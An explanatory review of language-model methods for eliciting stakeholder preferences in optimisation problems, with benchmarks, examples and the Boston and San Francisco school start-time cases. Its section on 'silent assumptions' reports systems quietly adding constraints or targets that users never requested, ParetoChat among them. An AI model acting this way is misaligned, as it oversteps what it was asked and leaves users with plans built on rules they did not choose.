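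In the experiment, 388 people each spent up to five minutes specifying their preferences about online articles, the ethics of stealing bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered GATE's questions, and others wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements of new cases. Taking speed into account, GATE did better than written descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in every domain, although the difference in the bread task could have been due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

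Questions can reveal exceptions that a written description misses. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking about an invented example could have revealed this exception earlier.

GATE does not estimate how useful an answer would be, and in this experiment the conversation ended when time ran out. It predicts yes-or-no judgements, so an optimiser would still have to turn the conversation into weights, limits or targets.

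### PEBOL: choosing questions from beliefs

Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, suspected that a language model alone would either dwell on preferences it already knew about or waste questions on unpromising options. In their system, PEBOL, a separate program keeps track of how much the person probably likes each option and uses this to guide the questions. For a list of films, the steps are:

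1. The program gives every film the same starting belief, a Beta(1, 1) distribution, under which any utility from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. It draws a random utility from each film's distribution and selects the film with the highest draw. Films that seem good have a better chance, but so do films it knows little about.
3. A language model picks a feature of that film that it has not asked about yet, such as a patriotic theme, and asks whether the person likes it.
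4. Another language model estimates, for every film, the probability w that its description fits the answer.
5. The program changes each film's distribution from Beta(α, β) to Beta(α + w, β + 1 − w), and the process returns to step 2.

The expected utility of a film is α/(α + β). Suppose a person says they want a children's film, and w is 0.9 for *The Lion King* and 0.1 for *Titanic*. The expected utility of *The Lion King* rises from 0.5 to 1.9/3, or about 0.63, and that of *Titanic* falls to about 0.37. The system can recommend the films with the highest expected utilities at any time.

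The random draws in step 2 are a technique called Thompson sampling. It balances promising options against uncertain ones, but it doesn't calculate the value of a question or account for the effort of answering it. PEBOL therefore has no built-in criterion for stopping, and the tests ended after ten questions.

In these tests, each simulated user liked one item out of 100. The score was 1 if that item came first in the recommendations, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, with 0 for anything outside the top ten. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27. GPT-3.5, which wrote PEBOL's questions, scored 0.12 when it ran the whole conversation itself, and the newer Gemini Pro scored 0.17. For recipes, PEBOL beat Gemini Pro only narrowly, by 0.17 to 0.16.

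The improvement may not come from how items are selected, because different ways of choosing the item in step 2, including always taking the current favourite, gave largely overlapping results. Keeping a record of earlier questions had a clearer effect. When the language model was not shown which features it had already asked about, the restaurant score fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

PEBOL is also poorly suited to trade-offs, because it asks yes-or-no questions about single features, which don't require the person to give anything up. Nearly everyone would say yes to a lower peak and yes to less disruption. To learn which matters more, the system has to make the person choose between them.

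### An interview followed by comparisons

*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) combines both kinds of question in a system for finding a home. A language model first interviews the person about firm limits, such as the highest acceptable rent, and ranks the features by importance. A program converts this ranking into rough starting weights. The person then makes 25 choices, each between two homes, and the program updates its estimate of their utility function after each one.

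To select each pair, the program looks for the homes x and x′ with the largest value of

E[max(u(x), u(x′))]

This is the expected utility of whichever home the person likes better. The pairs therefore tend to contain homes the person might want, so each comparison also shows them real candidates.

The researchers tested three ways of setting the starting weights, with a language model playing four types of home-seeker in Madrid. They measured how often the final utility function put two homes in the right order:

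| Starting weights | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| The language model ranks the features | 61.3% |
| The same standard weights for everybody | 60.5% |
| The language model states the weights directly | 48.8% |

Even after 25 comparisons, letting the language model state exact weights was no better than guessing, which would get about half of the pairs right. This fits the evidence that language models handle order better than size.

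Eichelbeck and colleagues report that rankings improved accuracy by 25 per cent over the direct weights. Compared with the standard weights, the gain was less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The standard weights already suited all four home-seekers, who probably all preferred a lower rent, so an interview might help more with people who have unusual tastes. Another possible reason for the small gain is that the formula for converting ranks into weights centres every weight on zero. A high rank makes a weight larger on average, but it doesn't determine whether the person wants more or less of the feature.

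### Silent assumptions

A system that doesn't ask about a missing requirement often fills the gap itself. Ge and colleagues call this a silent assumption if the system treats one answer as settled without confirming it. For example, a user who wants delivery routes may not say whether couriers must return to the depot. If the system assumes they must, it adds a constraint the user never requested. If it lists the point as unresolved, it has not made a silent assumption.

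The same thing happens with trade-offs. Ceyhan's ParetoChat made a silent assumption when it supplied a cost target that the user had not mentioned.

Ge and colleagues built OR-Clarify, a set of 100 optimisation problems from which they withheld 178 requirements in total. A system can question a simulated user, who answers truthfully but never volunteers information, and it must declare when it is ready to build the mathematical model. The main measure is how often the system has asked by then about every core requirement, meaning one whose omission would make the model substantially wrong or incomplete.

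The best off-the-shelf language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, managed this in 58.3 per cent of runs, whether the questions were open or multiple-choice.

Ge and colleagues also propose a method called InterOPT. In each round, a language model looks for missing information about matters such as the objectives, constraints and time limits, and adds what it finds to a running list. The model then decides whether to continue. If it does, it drafts three questions about items on the list and chooses one. The researchers compared this with other methods, all using the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro:

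| Question format | Method | Runs that covered all core requirements | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Baseline | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | Baseline with a separate check before stopping | 51.7% | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |
| Open | Baseline | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open | Baseline with a separate check before stopping | 49.4% | 0.42 | 5.6 |
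| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Open | Adapted version of GATE | 56.0% | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| Open | Interview stage of ORPilot, an existing modelling system | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |

With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT covered more than the other methods but asked about four times as many questions as the baseline. The average problem had fewer than two withheld requirements, so most of InterOPT's ten questions can't have uncovered a new one.

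With open questions, InterOPT stopped too early in 40.6 per cent of runs. Its list of gaps does not prevent this, because the model can declare itself ready while items on the list are unresolved. The simpler GATE and ORPilot methods asked a similar number of questions and covered slightly more.

Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer, but they need to let users write their own answer when none of the options is right. In the baseline runs, which allowed this, all three suggested answers were wrong about 12 per cent of the time. When users had to pick the closest answer instead, the share of runs that covered all core requirements fell from 50.6 to 44.7 per cent.

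Earlier evidence was more encouraging. In *Can an LLM Elicit Information from Users in Simple Optimization Modelling Dialogues?*, Abdullin, Mollá and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, now an old model, interview simulated users about simple textbook problems. Human raters judged that it elicited information nearly as well when it had to discover the problem's details as when it had seen them beforehand. But a conversation can seem competent to a reader and still miss a requirement, and simple problems have fewer requirements to miss.

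### Asking about what would change the plan

OR-Clarify counts a requirement if it could change the mathematics, even if the best solution would stay the same. Tang and colleagues apply a stricter test, closer to the value of information. For each missing fact, a solver looks for one plan that is best whether or not the fact is true. If such a plan exists, asking about that fact on its own can't improve the decision.

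In one problem, a sweet manufacturer has outdated prices for two ingredients. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the expected profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged, while correcting the price of maltose changes the best recipe. If the goal is to choose a recipe, only the maltose price is worth asking about.

Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, in which a simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records. Many facts that would change the plan have a "twin", a similar fact that would not. For instance, in the ride-service problem, it matters that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The system can question the operator before proposing a plan, and can then revise it up to twice if the operator rejects it. The loss in the table runs from 0 for a best plan to 1 for an unusable one.

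| Language model | Questions per task | First plans that were unusable | Loss, first plan | Loss, final plan | Loss when told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The models could solve most of these problems when they had all the facts, so their main weakness was finding out what they didn't know. The three that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins, which is only a slight preference for useful questions. That preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks where the solver could prove the best plan. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on these tasks but learned only 37 per cent of the facts that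 mattered.

The benchmark is harder than many real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. "Is anything different today?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher might mention the driver who has to be back early. The results therefore show that the models are poor at predicting which facts matter, but in practice a broad opening question might partly make up for this.

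### Asking or showing

Tang and colleagues' results also show how much a system can learn by proposing a plan. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet rejections of its plans reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. On the easy and medium tasks, the other three models ended with a loss of at most 0.13. On the 17 large tasks, all four models still had a loss of at least 0.77 after revising their plans.

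*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, by Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), allows a more direct comparison. Their benchmark tests whether language models can discover hidden information in three tasks:

- guessing an object within 20 questions
- answering a question to suit a user with one to three hidden preferences
- summarising a text for a user with hidden preferences about the summary

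In the two preference tasks, the system has up to ten rounds. In each round it asks one question and then writes an answer or summary, which a judge checks against the hidden preferences. The user normally sees only the questions. In a variant of the summary task, the user also sees each draft and can comment on it instead of answering the question. With three hidden preferences, this raised success rates from 64–80 per cent to 80–100 per cent, depending on the model and the type of text.

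But the simulated user could check each draft against a written list of its preferences, and real people have no such list. Tsaknakis and colleagues also doubt that many real users would examine drafts so actively.

Reported success rates across all three tasks range from 32 to 98 per cent, with some individual results lower still. With three hidden preferences, the four models succeeded 87 to 93 per cent of the time on medical questions but only 17 to 50 per cent on shopping. Knowing the type of object also helped. Claude 3.5 Haiku identified 90 per cent of the hidden fruits when it was told that the object was a fruit, and 7 per cent when it wasn't.

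The order of questions also mattered. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai but avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini began with general questions and found this out with its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions, local dishes and festivals, and needed five questions.

All four models were small and are now old. The judge, GPT-4o, followed its instructions in only 74 per cent of the question-answering conversations the researchers checked, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

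Showing someone a solution helps only if they can see what is wrong with it. A coordinator can see that a peak of 2,565 students is too high, but may not notice that a timetable requires a bus to be in two places at once. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, people played the operator and a program checked every plan for them, yet 43 per cent of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. This is a reason to ask about facts and rules before the solver runs, and to use solutions mainly to explore trade-offs.

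### When to stop

Language models can't reliably tell when they have asked enough, as InterOPT's early stopping shows. A fixed number of questions isn't a good solution either. In tests by Dong and colleagues, more questions improved the outcome at first and then made it worse, because the burden of asking outweighed the benefit. The best number varied with the task and the size of that burden.

A program that keeps probabilities for the possible weightings can use a more principled stopping rule. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using the value of information to decide when to stop. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) uses expected regret, the utility a person can expect to lose by taking one solution instead of another. In the example with schedules A and D, there is a 0.4 chance that D is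 better by 40 points, so recommending A has an expected regret of 16. If the chance falls to 0.05, the expected regret is 2. A system that stops when expected regret is below 5 would ask another question in the first case and recommend A in the second.

Both rules depend on the system's list of possibilities. If a parent's main concern is that siblings start at the same time, and the utility function has no term for this, the calculation may indicate that nothing is left to learn. An open question such as "Is there anything else this timetable should take into account?" can reveal the gap, but the question's value is hard to calculate because the system can't list the possible answers.

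The penalty for asking a question is also difficult to set. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although answering yes or no takes much less effort than writing a paragraph. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead applies a penalty that grows with each word beyond a certain length in a message from the user or the system. This penalises long questions as well as questions that need long answers.

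Trade-off questions also differ in how much effort they take to answer. *QUIVER* (2026) chooses between asking which of two outcomes a person prefers and asking how far one objective would have to change to make them equally good. It assumes that the second kind takes 15 per cent more effort, so it asks that kind only if the answer is expected to provide at least 15 per cent more information. But answers to the two kinds of question can imply opposite priorities, as they did in the road-safety experiment, so the easier question may not measure the same preference.

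Tests with simulated stakeholders show little about the burden of answering questions. Extra rounds helped in Ceyhan's tests, and InterOPT did better with ten questions, but a busy parent might give up or start answering carelessly long before the tenth. Careless answers would make each further question less useful, as in the example where the coordinator was right only 80 per cent of the time.

More is at stake in a timetable for 5,857 students than in a restaurant recommendation, so the system can justify asking many more questions. However, the person answering them does all the work, while most of the benefit may go to other families. Dong and colleagues argue that users should always be free to decline a question or proceed without answering. If a coordinator does so, the system can list its assumptions beside the timetable.

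## Can a language model stand in for a stakeholder?

Researchers use language models in place of stakeholders for two purposes. One is to test a conversational optimiser, as Drossman, Ceyhan and others have done. The researchers choose the simulated stakeholder's utility function, so they can calculate how good each final solution is. The other is to supply preferences for a real decision, because asking everyone affected would take too long. In that case there is no predefined right answer, and the model may give plausible weights that don't match what any real person wants.

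### Testing a system with preferences the researcher has fixed

The school experiment and the ParetoChat tests gave their simulated stakeholders very different knowledge of their own preferences.

| | School experiment | ParetoChat tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the stakeholder knows at the start | Its utility table, its thresholds and the highest utility it can reach | The objectives and a user guide to the method, but not its utility function |
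| What it learns from each solution | Whether the solution is the best, or which wishes it satisfies | The solution's exact score |
| Why a preference is missing from the first request | The stakeholder doesn't mention it | The stakeholder doesn't know it yet |

The school experiment can show whether a conversation brings out a wish the stakeholder already holds, but not how often real people leave such wishes out, because the instructions largely determine what the stakeholder mentions first. If the Ortega parent's character description had begun with crowded buses instead of an early start, the opening request would probably have been about the peak.

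Ceyhan's simulated stakeholder is closer to a coordinator who has never weighed peak load against disruption. It has instructions to explore first and then concentrate on promising solutions, so the tests can show whether a method helps someone find out what they like. But exact scores are far more informative than a person's reactions. Take the coordinator who would always accept one more minute of average change for 50 fewer students at the peak. With load in hundreds of students, this person's penalties are 59.80 for schedule A and 60.56 for schedule B. A simulated stakeholder that received these two scores, and guessed that they came from a weighted sum, could write

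25.65a + 8.5b = 59.80

24.53a + 11.5b = 60.56

and solve for a = 2 and b = 1. It would then know its entire utility function after seeing two schedules. A real coordinator would notice only that A and B seem about equally good.

Both designs keep the utility function fixed throughout the conversation, so neither can detect a system steering a stakeholder's preferences. A system might persuade a real parent to want a later start, but it cannot change the utility table of a simulated one.

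Drossman and colleagues gave their simulated stakeholders a description of their preferences in ordinary language, a utility table and a scoring tool. They discuss the drawbacks of each. The description leaves room for interpretation, the table may leak into the conversation, and frequent use of the tool can make the conversation unnatural.

### Do simulated stakeholders behave like people?

The main argument for simulation is that tests with people are expensive and, as Drossman and colleagues point out, the same people may not be available when somebody builds a better system. They also cite research in which language models convincingly imitated people with different personalities and ways of speaking. However, a model that sounds like a parent can still mention things a parent would leave out, or continue when a parent would give up.

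Drossman and colleagues expect newer language models to make more realistic stakeholders, but they could also make less realistic ones. A stronger model may find it easier to work out the best schedule from its utility table before the conversation begins, which no parent could do.

Comparisons of language models with people in other settings give some reason for caution. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which language models behaved very differently from people in a game of strategic reasoning, and another in which groups of simulated debaters converged more strongly than groups of people. Simulated users may also reveal more at the start than people do, as in the example from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

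These differences could bias a comparison between one-shot requests and conversations in either direction. A simulated stakeholder that reveals too much at the start makes one-shot requests look better than they would be with people, while one that reads every timetable carefully, however many it sees, does the same for conversations.

Comparing two systems is safer than relying on a single success rate, because both face the same simulated stakeholder. But the comparison is fair only if the stakeholder's unrealistic traits help both systems equally. For example, Ceyhan's longer conversations let ParetoChat overtake the reference point method on the three-objective problems, but Ceyhan did not rerun the reference point method with an equally patient stakeholder, which might have improved its results too.

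Researchers could check this directly by giving people the same utility tables and paying them according to the schedule they reach. They could then compare people and language models on how many wishes they state in their first message, how often their reactions contradict the table, and how soon they give up. Drossman and colleagues report no such comparison, and Ceyhan's simulation study had no human participants.

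### LISTEN: one statement, then a substitute

Some systems go further and let a language model react to solutions on a real person's behalf. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods for choosing one option from a list that is too long to read. The person writes a statement of their priorities and takes no further part, and the language model does the reacting that a stakeholder would do in a conversation.

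LISTEN-U refines a weighted sum:

1. The language model reads the statement and gives each numerical objective a weight.
2. A program rescales every objective to run from 0 to 1 and finds the option with the highest weighted sum.
3. The language model sees that option in its original units, together with details such as the brand or airline, and proposes new weights.
4. The program searches the whole list again, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

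LISTEN-T runs a tournament and needs no utility function:

1. The program draws a random batch of options.
2. The language model picks the one that best fits the statement.
3. After several batches, the language model chooses a winner from among the batch winners.

In the school problem, LISTEN-U could never return schedule B as long as its weights favour lower load and less change, but LISTEN-T could if B appeared in a batch. However, LISTEN-T's tournament may miss most of a long list. With 24 batches of ten, for example, it would cover fewer than 5 per cent of 4,938 exam timetables. It would still have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the best 100, so it is better suited to finding a good option than the best one.

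Unlike most tests of this kind, this one had a human answer to compare with. For each task, one experienced person wrote the statement and then ranked the most relevant options. Jovine and colleagues ran each method 50 times with each of two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and recorded where the method's choice came in the person's ranking. The last column below shows the results for Llama.

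| Task | Options | Options the person ranked | Concordance | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University exam timetable | 4,938 | 100 | 0.001 | LISTEN-U |
| Flight, Chicago to New York | 903 | 20 | 0.003 | LISTEN-T |
| Flight, New York to Chicago | 800 | 17 | 0.005 | LISTEN-T |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 0.232 | LISTEN-U |
| Flight, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 0.326 | LISTEN-U |

Concordance is meant to predict whether a weighted sum will work. The researchers generate 1,000 weighted sums with random weights between −1 and 1, and count how often the winner is the person's favourite option. For the headphones this happened 23 per cent of the time.

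Concordance depends partly on the length of the list. Every weighted sum picks one winner, so the average option wins 1 time in 77 for headphones but only 1 time in 4,938 for exam timetables. Low concordance means that random weights rarely work, but some weights still might. This may help explain why LISTEN-U did best on the exam timetables even though they had the lowest concordance. The expert had also treated the top 100 timetables as equally good, so LISTEN-U had many acceptable answers.

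The two methods differed most clearly when people had firm requirements. The Chicago traveller would pay no more than $400 and could not leave before 12:30 on Friday. A weighted sum may let a cheap fare make up for a departure time that the traveller cannot accept. On this task, LISTEN-U did little better than picking at random. When Jovine and colleagues added a strict budget and required features to the headphone request, concordance fell from 0.232 to 0.053 and LISTEN-U got worse, while LISTEN-T did about as well as before.

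The exam result is weaker evidence than it seems that a language model can represent a particular person. Removing the expert's statement made almost no difference with Llama, because the definitions of the objectives already made it obvious that fewer clashes and back-to-back exams are better. The statement was also largely a ranked list of priorities, which a solver could have followed directly with a lexicographic method. The headphone buyer had more personal tastes, such as preferring heavier headphones because light ones can feel poorly made. LISTEN-U did much worse without this buyer's statement.

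Jovine and colleagues also scored the methods by fitting a weighted sum to each person's ranking and using it as the utility function. For the flight from New York to Chicago, LISTEN-U had the highest utility of any method, although it was the worst according to the person's own ranking. Tests with simulated stakeholders also assume a form for the utility function, and the wrong form can make the worse method look better.

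### Three simulated staff members rate a clinic's priorities

To examine what researchers can check without a human ranking, Boresta and colleagues used role-playing language models to supply weights for two healthcare problems. They tested whether the weights were stable and changed sensibly with circumstances, and whether uncertainty about them would change the decision.

The first problem was to schedule appointments at an outpatient clinic while minimising patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. Three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that runs on a local computer, played a doctor, a scheduler and an intake worker who speaks for patients. Each rated the importance of all three objectives from 1 to 9. The program averaged repeated ratings of each objective, then divided each average by the sum of the averages, so average ratings of 8 for waiting,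 4 for idle time and 6 for overtime would become weights of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.33.

These ratings have the same flaw as answers to the question "How important is cost?" The prompt did not include ranges for the objectives, or the fact that the optimiser would later divide waiting by 120 minutes but idle time and overtime by 60. A rating of 8 for waiting therefore did not correspond to any particular trade-off between minutes of waiting and minutes of overtime.

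The ratings did respond to circumstances. The researchers wrote descriptions of ten invented clinics, then altered each one. When they made the average wait 25 to 40 minutes longer, all three roles rated waiting as more important, by 0.5 to 0.7 points. When they made the day later and the expected overtime longer, the rating for overtime rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Each role also gave more weight than the others to its own concern: waiting for the intake worker, overtime for the doctor and idle time for the scheduler. This held in all 12 comparisons (three roles in four conditions, including one with no clinic description).

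The researchers then tried three ways of bringing the ratings closer together over three rounds. In the first, the agents saw each other's ratings and revised their own. In the second, they also exchanged one-sentence reasons and objections. In the third, a program that used no language model moved each rating 35 per cent of the way towards the group average in every round, which left 0.65³, or about 27 per cent, of the original difference.

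| Method | Role still favours its own concern | Unclear | Role now favours it less than the others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange of ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchange of ratings and reasons | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Discussion erased or reversed most of the differences between roles, even though every prompt included instructions to stay faithful to the role and not to change ratings just to reach consensus. The agents' ratings also varied less with circumstances after discussion. The extra importance they gave overtime on a late-running day fell from an average of 2.5 points to 1.0 after they exchanged ratings, and to 1.3 when they also gave reasons.

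Averaging kept the role differences because it shrinks every gap in the ratings by the same proportion, which preserves their order. Its perfect result follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence that the averaged weights are better, but it shows that a compromise can be reached without erasing the differences between roles.

Discussion also did not reliably produce agreement. On late-running days, the spread between the agents' weights roughly doubled. The agents had lost much of what distinguished a doctor from a scheduler, but they still disagreed. Anyone who used such a discussion to balance the interests of patients and staff could end up with weights that represented neither group.

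### Choices that depend on which option comes first

Ratings do not require anyone to give something up, so for the second problem Boresta and colleagues asked for choices instead. In this problem, a hospital can open a minor injuries unit for more hours each week, which shortens waits in the emergency department but uses more staff time. An earlier simulation had produced 11 Pareto-optimal plans, which form 55 pairs. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, chose between the plans in the role of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. Each pair was presented twice, once in each order.

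The researchers estimated the trade-off with this formula for the probability of choosing the plan with the shorter wait:

σ(θ₁·Δw − θ₂·Δc + γz)

Here Δw is how much shorter the wait is and Δc is how many more opening hours the plan needs, both rescaled. The term z is 1 if the plan comes first and −1 if it comes second, and σ turns any number into a probability. The weight on waiting is θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂), and γ measures the effect of order. The researchers fitted the formula to 24 pairs and tested it on the other 31. If the model's choices reflect a real trade-off, this formula should predict them better than one that uses only the order.

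| Model and role | Same choice in both orders | Chose the plan that was better on both objectives | Weight on waiting (95% interval) | Did waits and hours improve prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 26% | 7 of 10 | 0.70 (0.00–1.00) | Unclear |
| 9B, physician | 19% | 9 of 10 | 1.00 (0.00–1.00) | Unclear |
| 9B, operations | 23% | 8 of 10 | 1.00 (0.55–1.00) | Unclear |
| 27B, patient | 35% | 10 of 10 | 0.75 (0.71–1.00) | Yes |
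| 27B, physician | 29% | 10 of 10 | 0.72 (0.67–1.00) | Unclear |
| 27B, operations | 61% | 10 of 10 | 0.64 (0.58–0.80) | Yes |

Choosing at random would give the same answer in both orders about half the time. Five of the six combinations did worse than that, because the models tended to choose whichever plan came first. The 9B model chose the first option 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

The third column comes from five extra pairs, again shown in both orders, in which one plan had both a shorter wait and fewer opening hours. The 9B model chose the worse plan in 6 of 30 cases, always when the better plan came second. The 27B model never did, but its preferences were still not stable, because its choices depended heavily on order when the plans involved a trade-off.

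The same bias could affect LISTEN-T, in which a language model picks from a list in every round. Jovine and colleagues did not report testing whether the order of the list changed the winner. A simple precaution is to present each pair in both orders and discard choices that change, but this would have discarded about four-fifths of the 9B physician's pairs.

### Choosing a solution when the weights are uncertain

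Instead of trusting one set of weights, an optimiser can allow for a range. Robust optimisation looks for the solution whose worst result across the range is as good as possible:

minimise over solutions x: the largest value of λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x), over all plausible weights λ

Suppose that in the school problem the weight on peak load could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, with both objectives rescaled to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

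| Schedule | Score with 30% on load | Score with 70% on load | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.504 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| C | 0.699 | 0.631 | 0.699 |
| D | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.700 |

Schedule B is the robust choice because it limits the damage if the weights are wrong, but it is not the best schedule for anyone whose preferences are a weighted sum. If asking the coordinator could establish which end of the range was right, the system could choose A or D and score 0.300.

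Boresta and colleagues applied this method to a clinic session with seven patients. The weights came from the agents' discussion, with reasons, of the late-running days. On average, overtime had a weight of 0.42, waiting 0.41 and idle time 0.18. These are the two leading schedules:

| Waiting, idle time and overtime (minutes) | Score with average weights | Worst score within the range |
|---|---|---|
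| 50, 15, 6 | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| 23, 25, 16 | 0.263 | 0.283 |

The first schedule is better under the average weights, but the robust method selects the second because the first would be a poor choice if waiting mattered more than the average suggests. This adds ten minutes of overtime, the objective with the largest average weight.

Allowing for uncertainty changed the schedule in 10 of 16 such comparisons. It did so in all four that used weights from before the discussion, but in only one of the four that used weights from the discussion with reasons. In the hospital problem, it changed the plan in five of six comparisons. With the 27B patient, for example, the unit's opening hours fell from 74 to 56 a week and the average wait rose by about a minute.

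The hospital figure depends on the single weight used for comparison. Boresta and colleagues used the average of many re-estimates, which can differ from the weight that best fits the actual choices. Compared with the best-fitting weight, the robust method changed the plan in only three of six cases, all with the 9B model.

A robust solution also depends on the range of weights it covers. For the 9B patient and physician, the range was every weight from 0 to 1, so the method returned the same plan for both, and their choices did not affect it. And if every simulated patient underestimates how much real patients mind waiting, the true weight may lie outside the range. The method is more useful as a warning that the uncertainty matters to the decision, which is the case when the robust solution differs from the ordinary one. Asking a real stakeholder is then more likely to be worth the effort.

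All three Qwen models are small by current standards, and the researchers ran the two larger ones in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The 27B model did better than the 9B one, so a leading model might show much less order bias. But a model that answers consistently could still be wrong about patients. Boresta and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they recommend that the next step be to give people and language models the same tasks.

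Even if a language model represented stakeholders' preferences accurately, using it in their place would exclude them from the process. According to Drossman and colleagues, an earlier attempt to optimise school start times in Boston failed because stakeholders felt excluded, and weights from simulated parents would not have solved that problem.

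## What happens when real stakeholders use these systems?

On 6 December 2017, Boston's school committee voted unanimously for a timetable that an algorithm had produced, and 16 days later the city dropped it. Two of the researchers behind the algorithm later helped San Francisco change the start times of all its public schools. Neither city used a language model, but both projects had to satisfy thousands of real families, and tests with simulated stakeholders cannot reproduce that.

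### Boston's timetable lasted 16 days

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed Boston's algorithm. The district wanted later starts for high schools, an even spread of good start times across racial groups, and lower bus costs. Associated Press (2017) reported that more than 94 per cent of students in grades 7 to 12 would start at 8:00 or later, up from 27 per cent. To limit bus costs, the plan gave younger children earlier start times. Some would start at 7:15 and finish at 1:15, according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*.

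Law professor Ellen Goodman's essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) describes the reaction to the plan, which changed 84 per cent of start times. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and some families with children of different ages faced three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reported that Superintendent Tommy Chang then withdrew it, writing that it disrupted family schedules more than the district had intended.

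The district had consulted people beforehand, reaching about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. But Goodman writes that the consultation did not show families how their days would change or let them try out the model. A parent could agree that younger children should start earlier and find out only in December that this meant a 7:15 start.

The plan also didn't account for how hard the change would be for the households it was meant to help. It would have spread start times evenly, with about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group starting between 8:00 and 9:00. Most families wanted that time, and white students had been the most likely to get it. Yet the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People opposed the plan, because lower-income households have less flexibility to adjust to a new schedule.

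Goodman thinks families who had worked with an early version might have chosen more stability, even if it made the timetable less equal. She also accepts that too many families might have rejected the changes however well the district explained them. Boston kept the team's new bus routes, which saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

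### San Francisco gave officials a spreadsheet

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston project, to help it comply with a California law on later start times. Delarue, Lian and Martin describe the result in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* as the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States.

The Boston algorithm needed about 30 minutes to produce a timetable. For San Francisco, the researchers used a simpler estimate of transport costs, which cut the time to tens of seconds. They narrowed the options to a few thousand schedules that fit the bus budget and put them into a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes to impose constraints, and the spreadsheet returned the best schedules that met them, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works.

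The stakeholders made requests by ticking boxes, not by typing in ordinary language to a chatbot. Each box had a fixed meaning, so there was no language model that could misinterpret a request. But the stakeholders could ask only for things the researchers had provided a box for.

Accounts differ on who used the tools. Drossman and colleagues list principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators. UVA Darden refers to policymakers, and *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the professional society INFORMS, refers to district leaders. This matters because officials could use a tool to explore trade-offs without learning what parents would accept.

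The district chose its schedule by April 2021 and moved all 133 schools to start times of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30 that year, saving almost $5.5 million annually. The schedule also gave many neighbouring elementary schools the same finishing time so their teachers could train together. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the same three start times for several early-education programmes.

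Delarue and his co-authors say that the officials began with competing objectives that were not well defined, let alone ranked. They report that using the tools independently helped the officials identify their priorities far more efficiently. This is the researchers' own account, and a record of the trade-offs each official would accept before and after using the spreadsheet would be stronger evidence that the officials' preferences changed.

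San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. The law required a change, and classes were online in 2020–21, so the district could introduce the new times when schools reopened. Comparing the two cities therefore cannot show how much the spreadsheet contributed.

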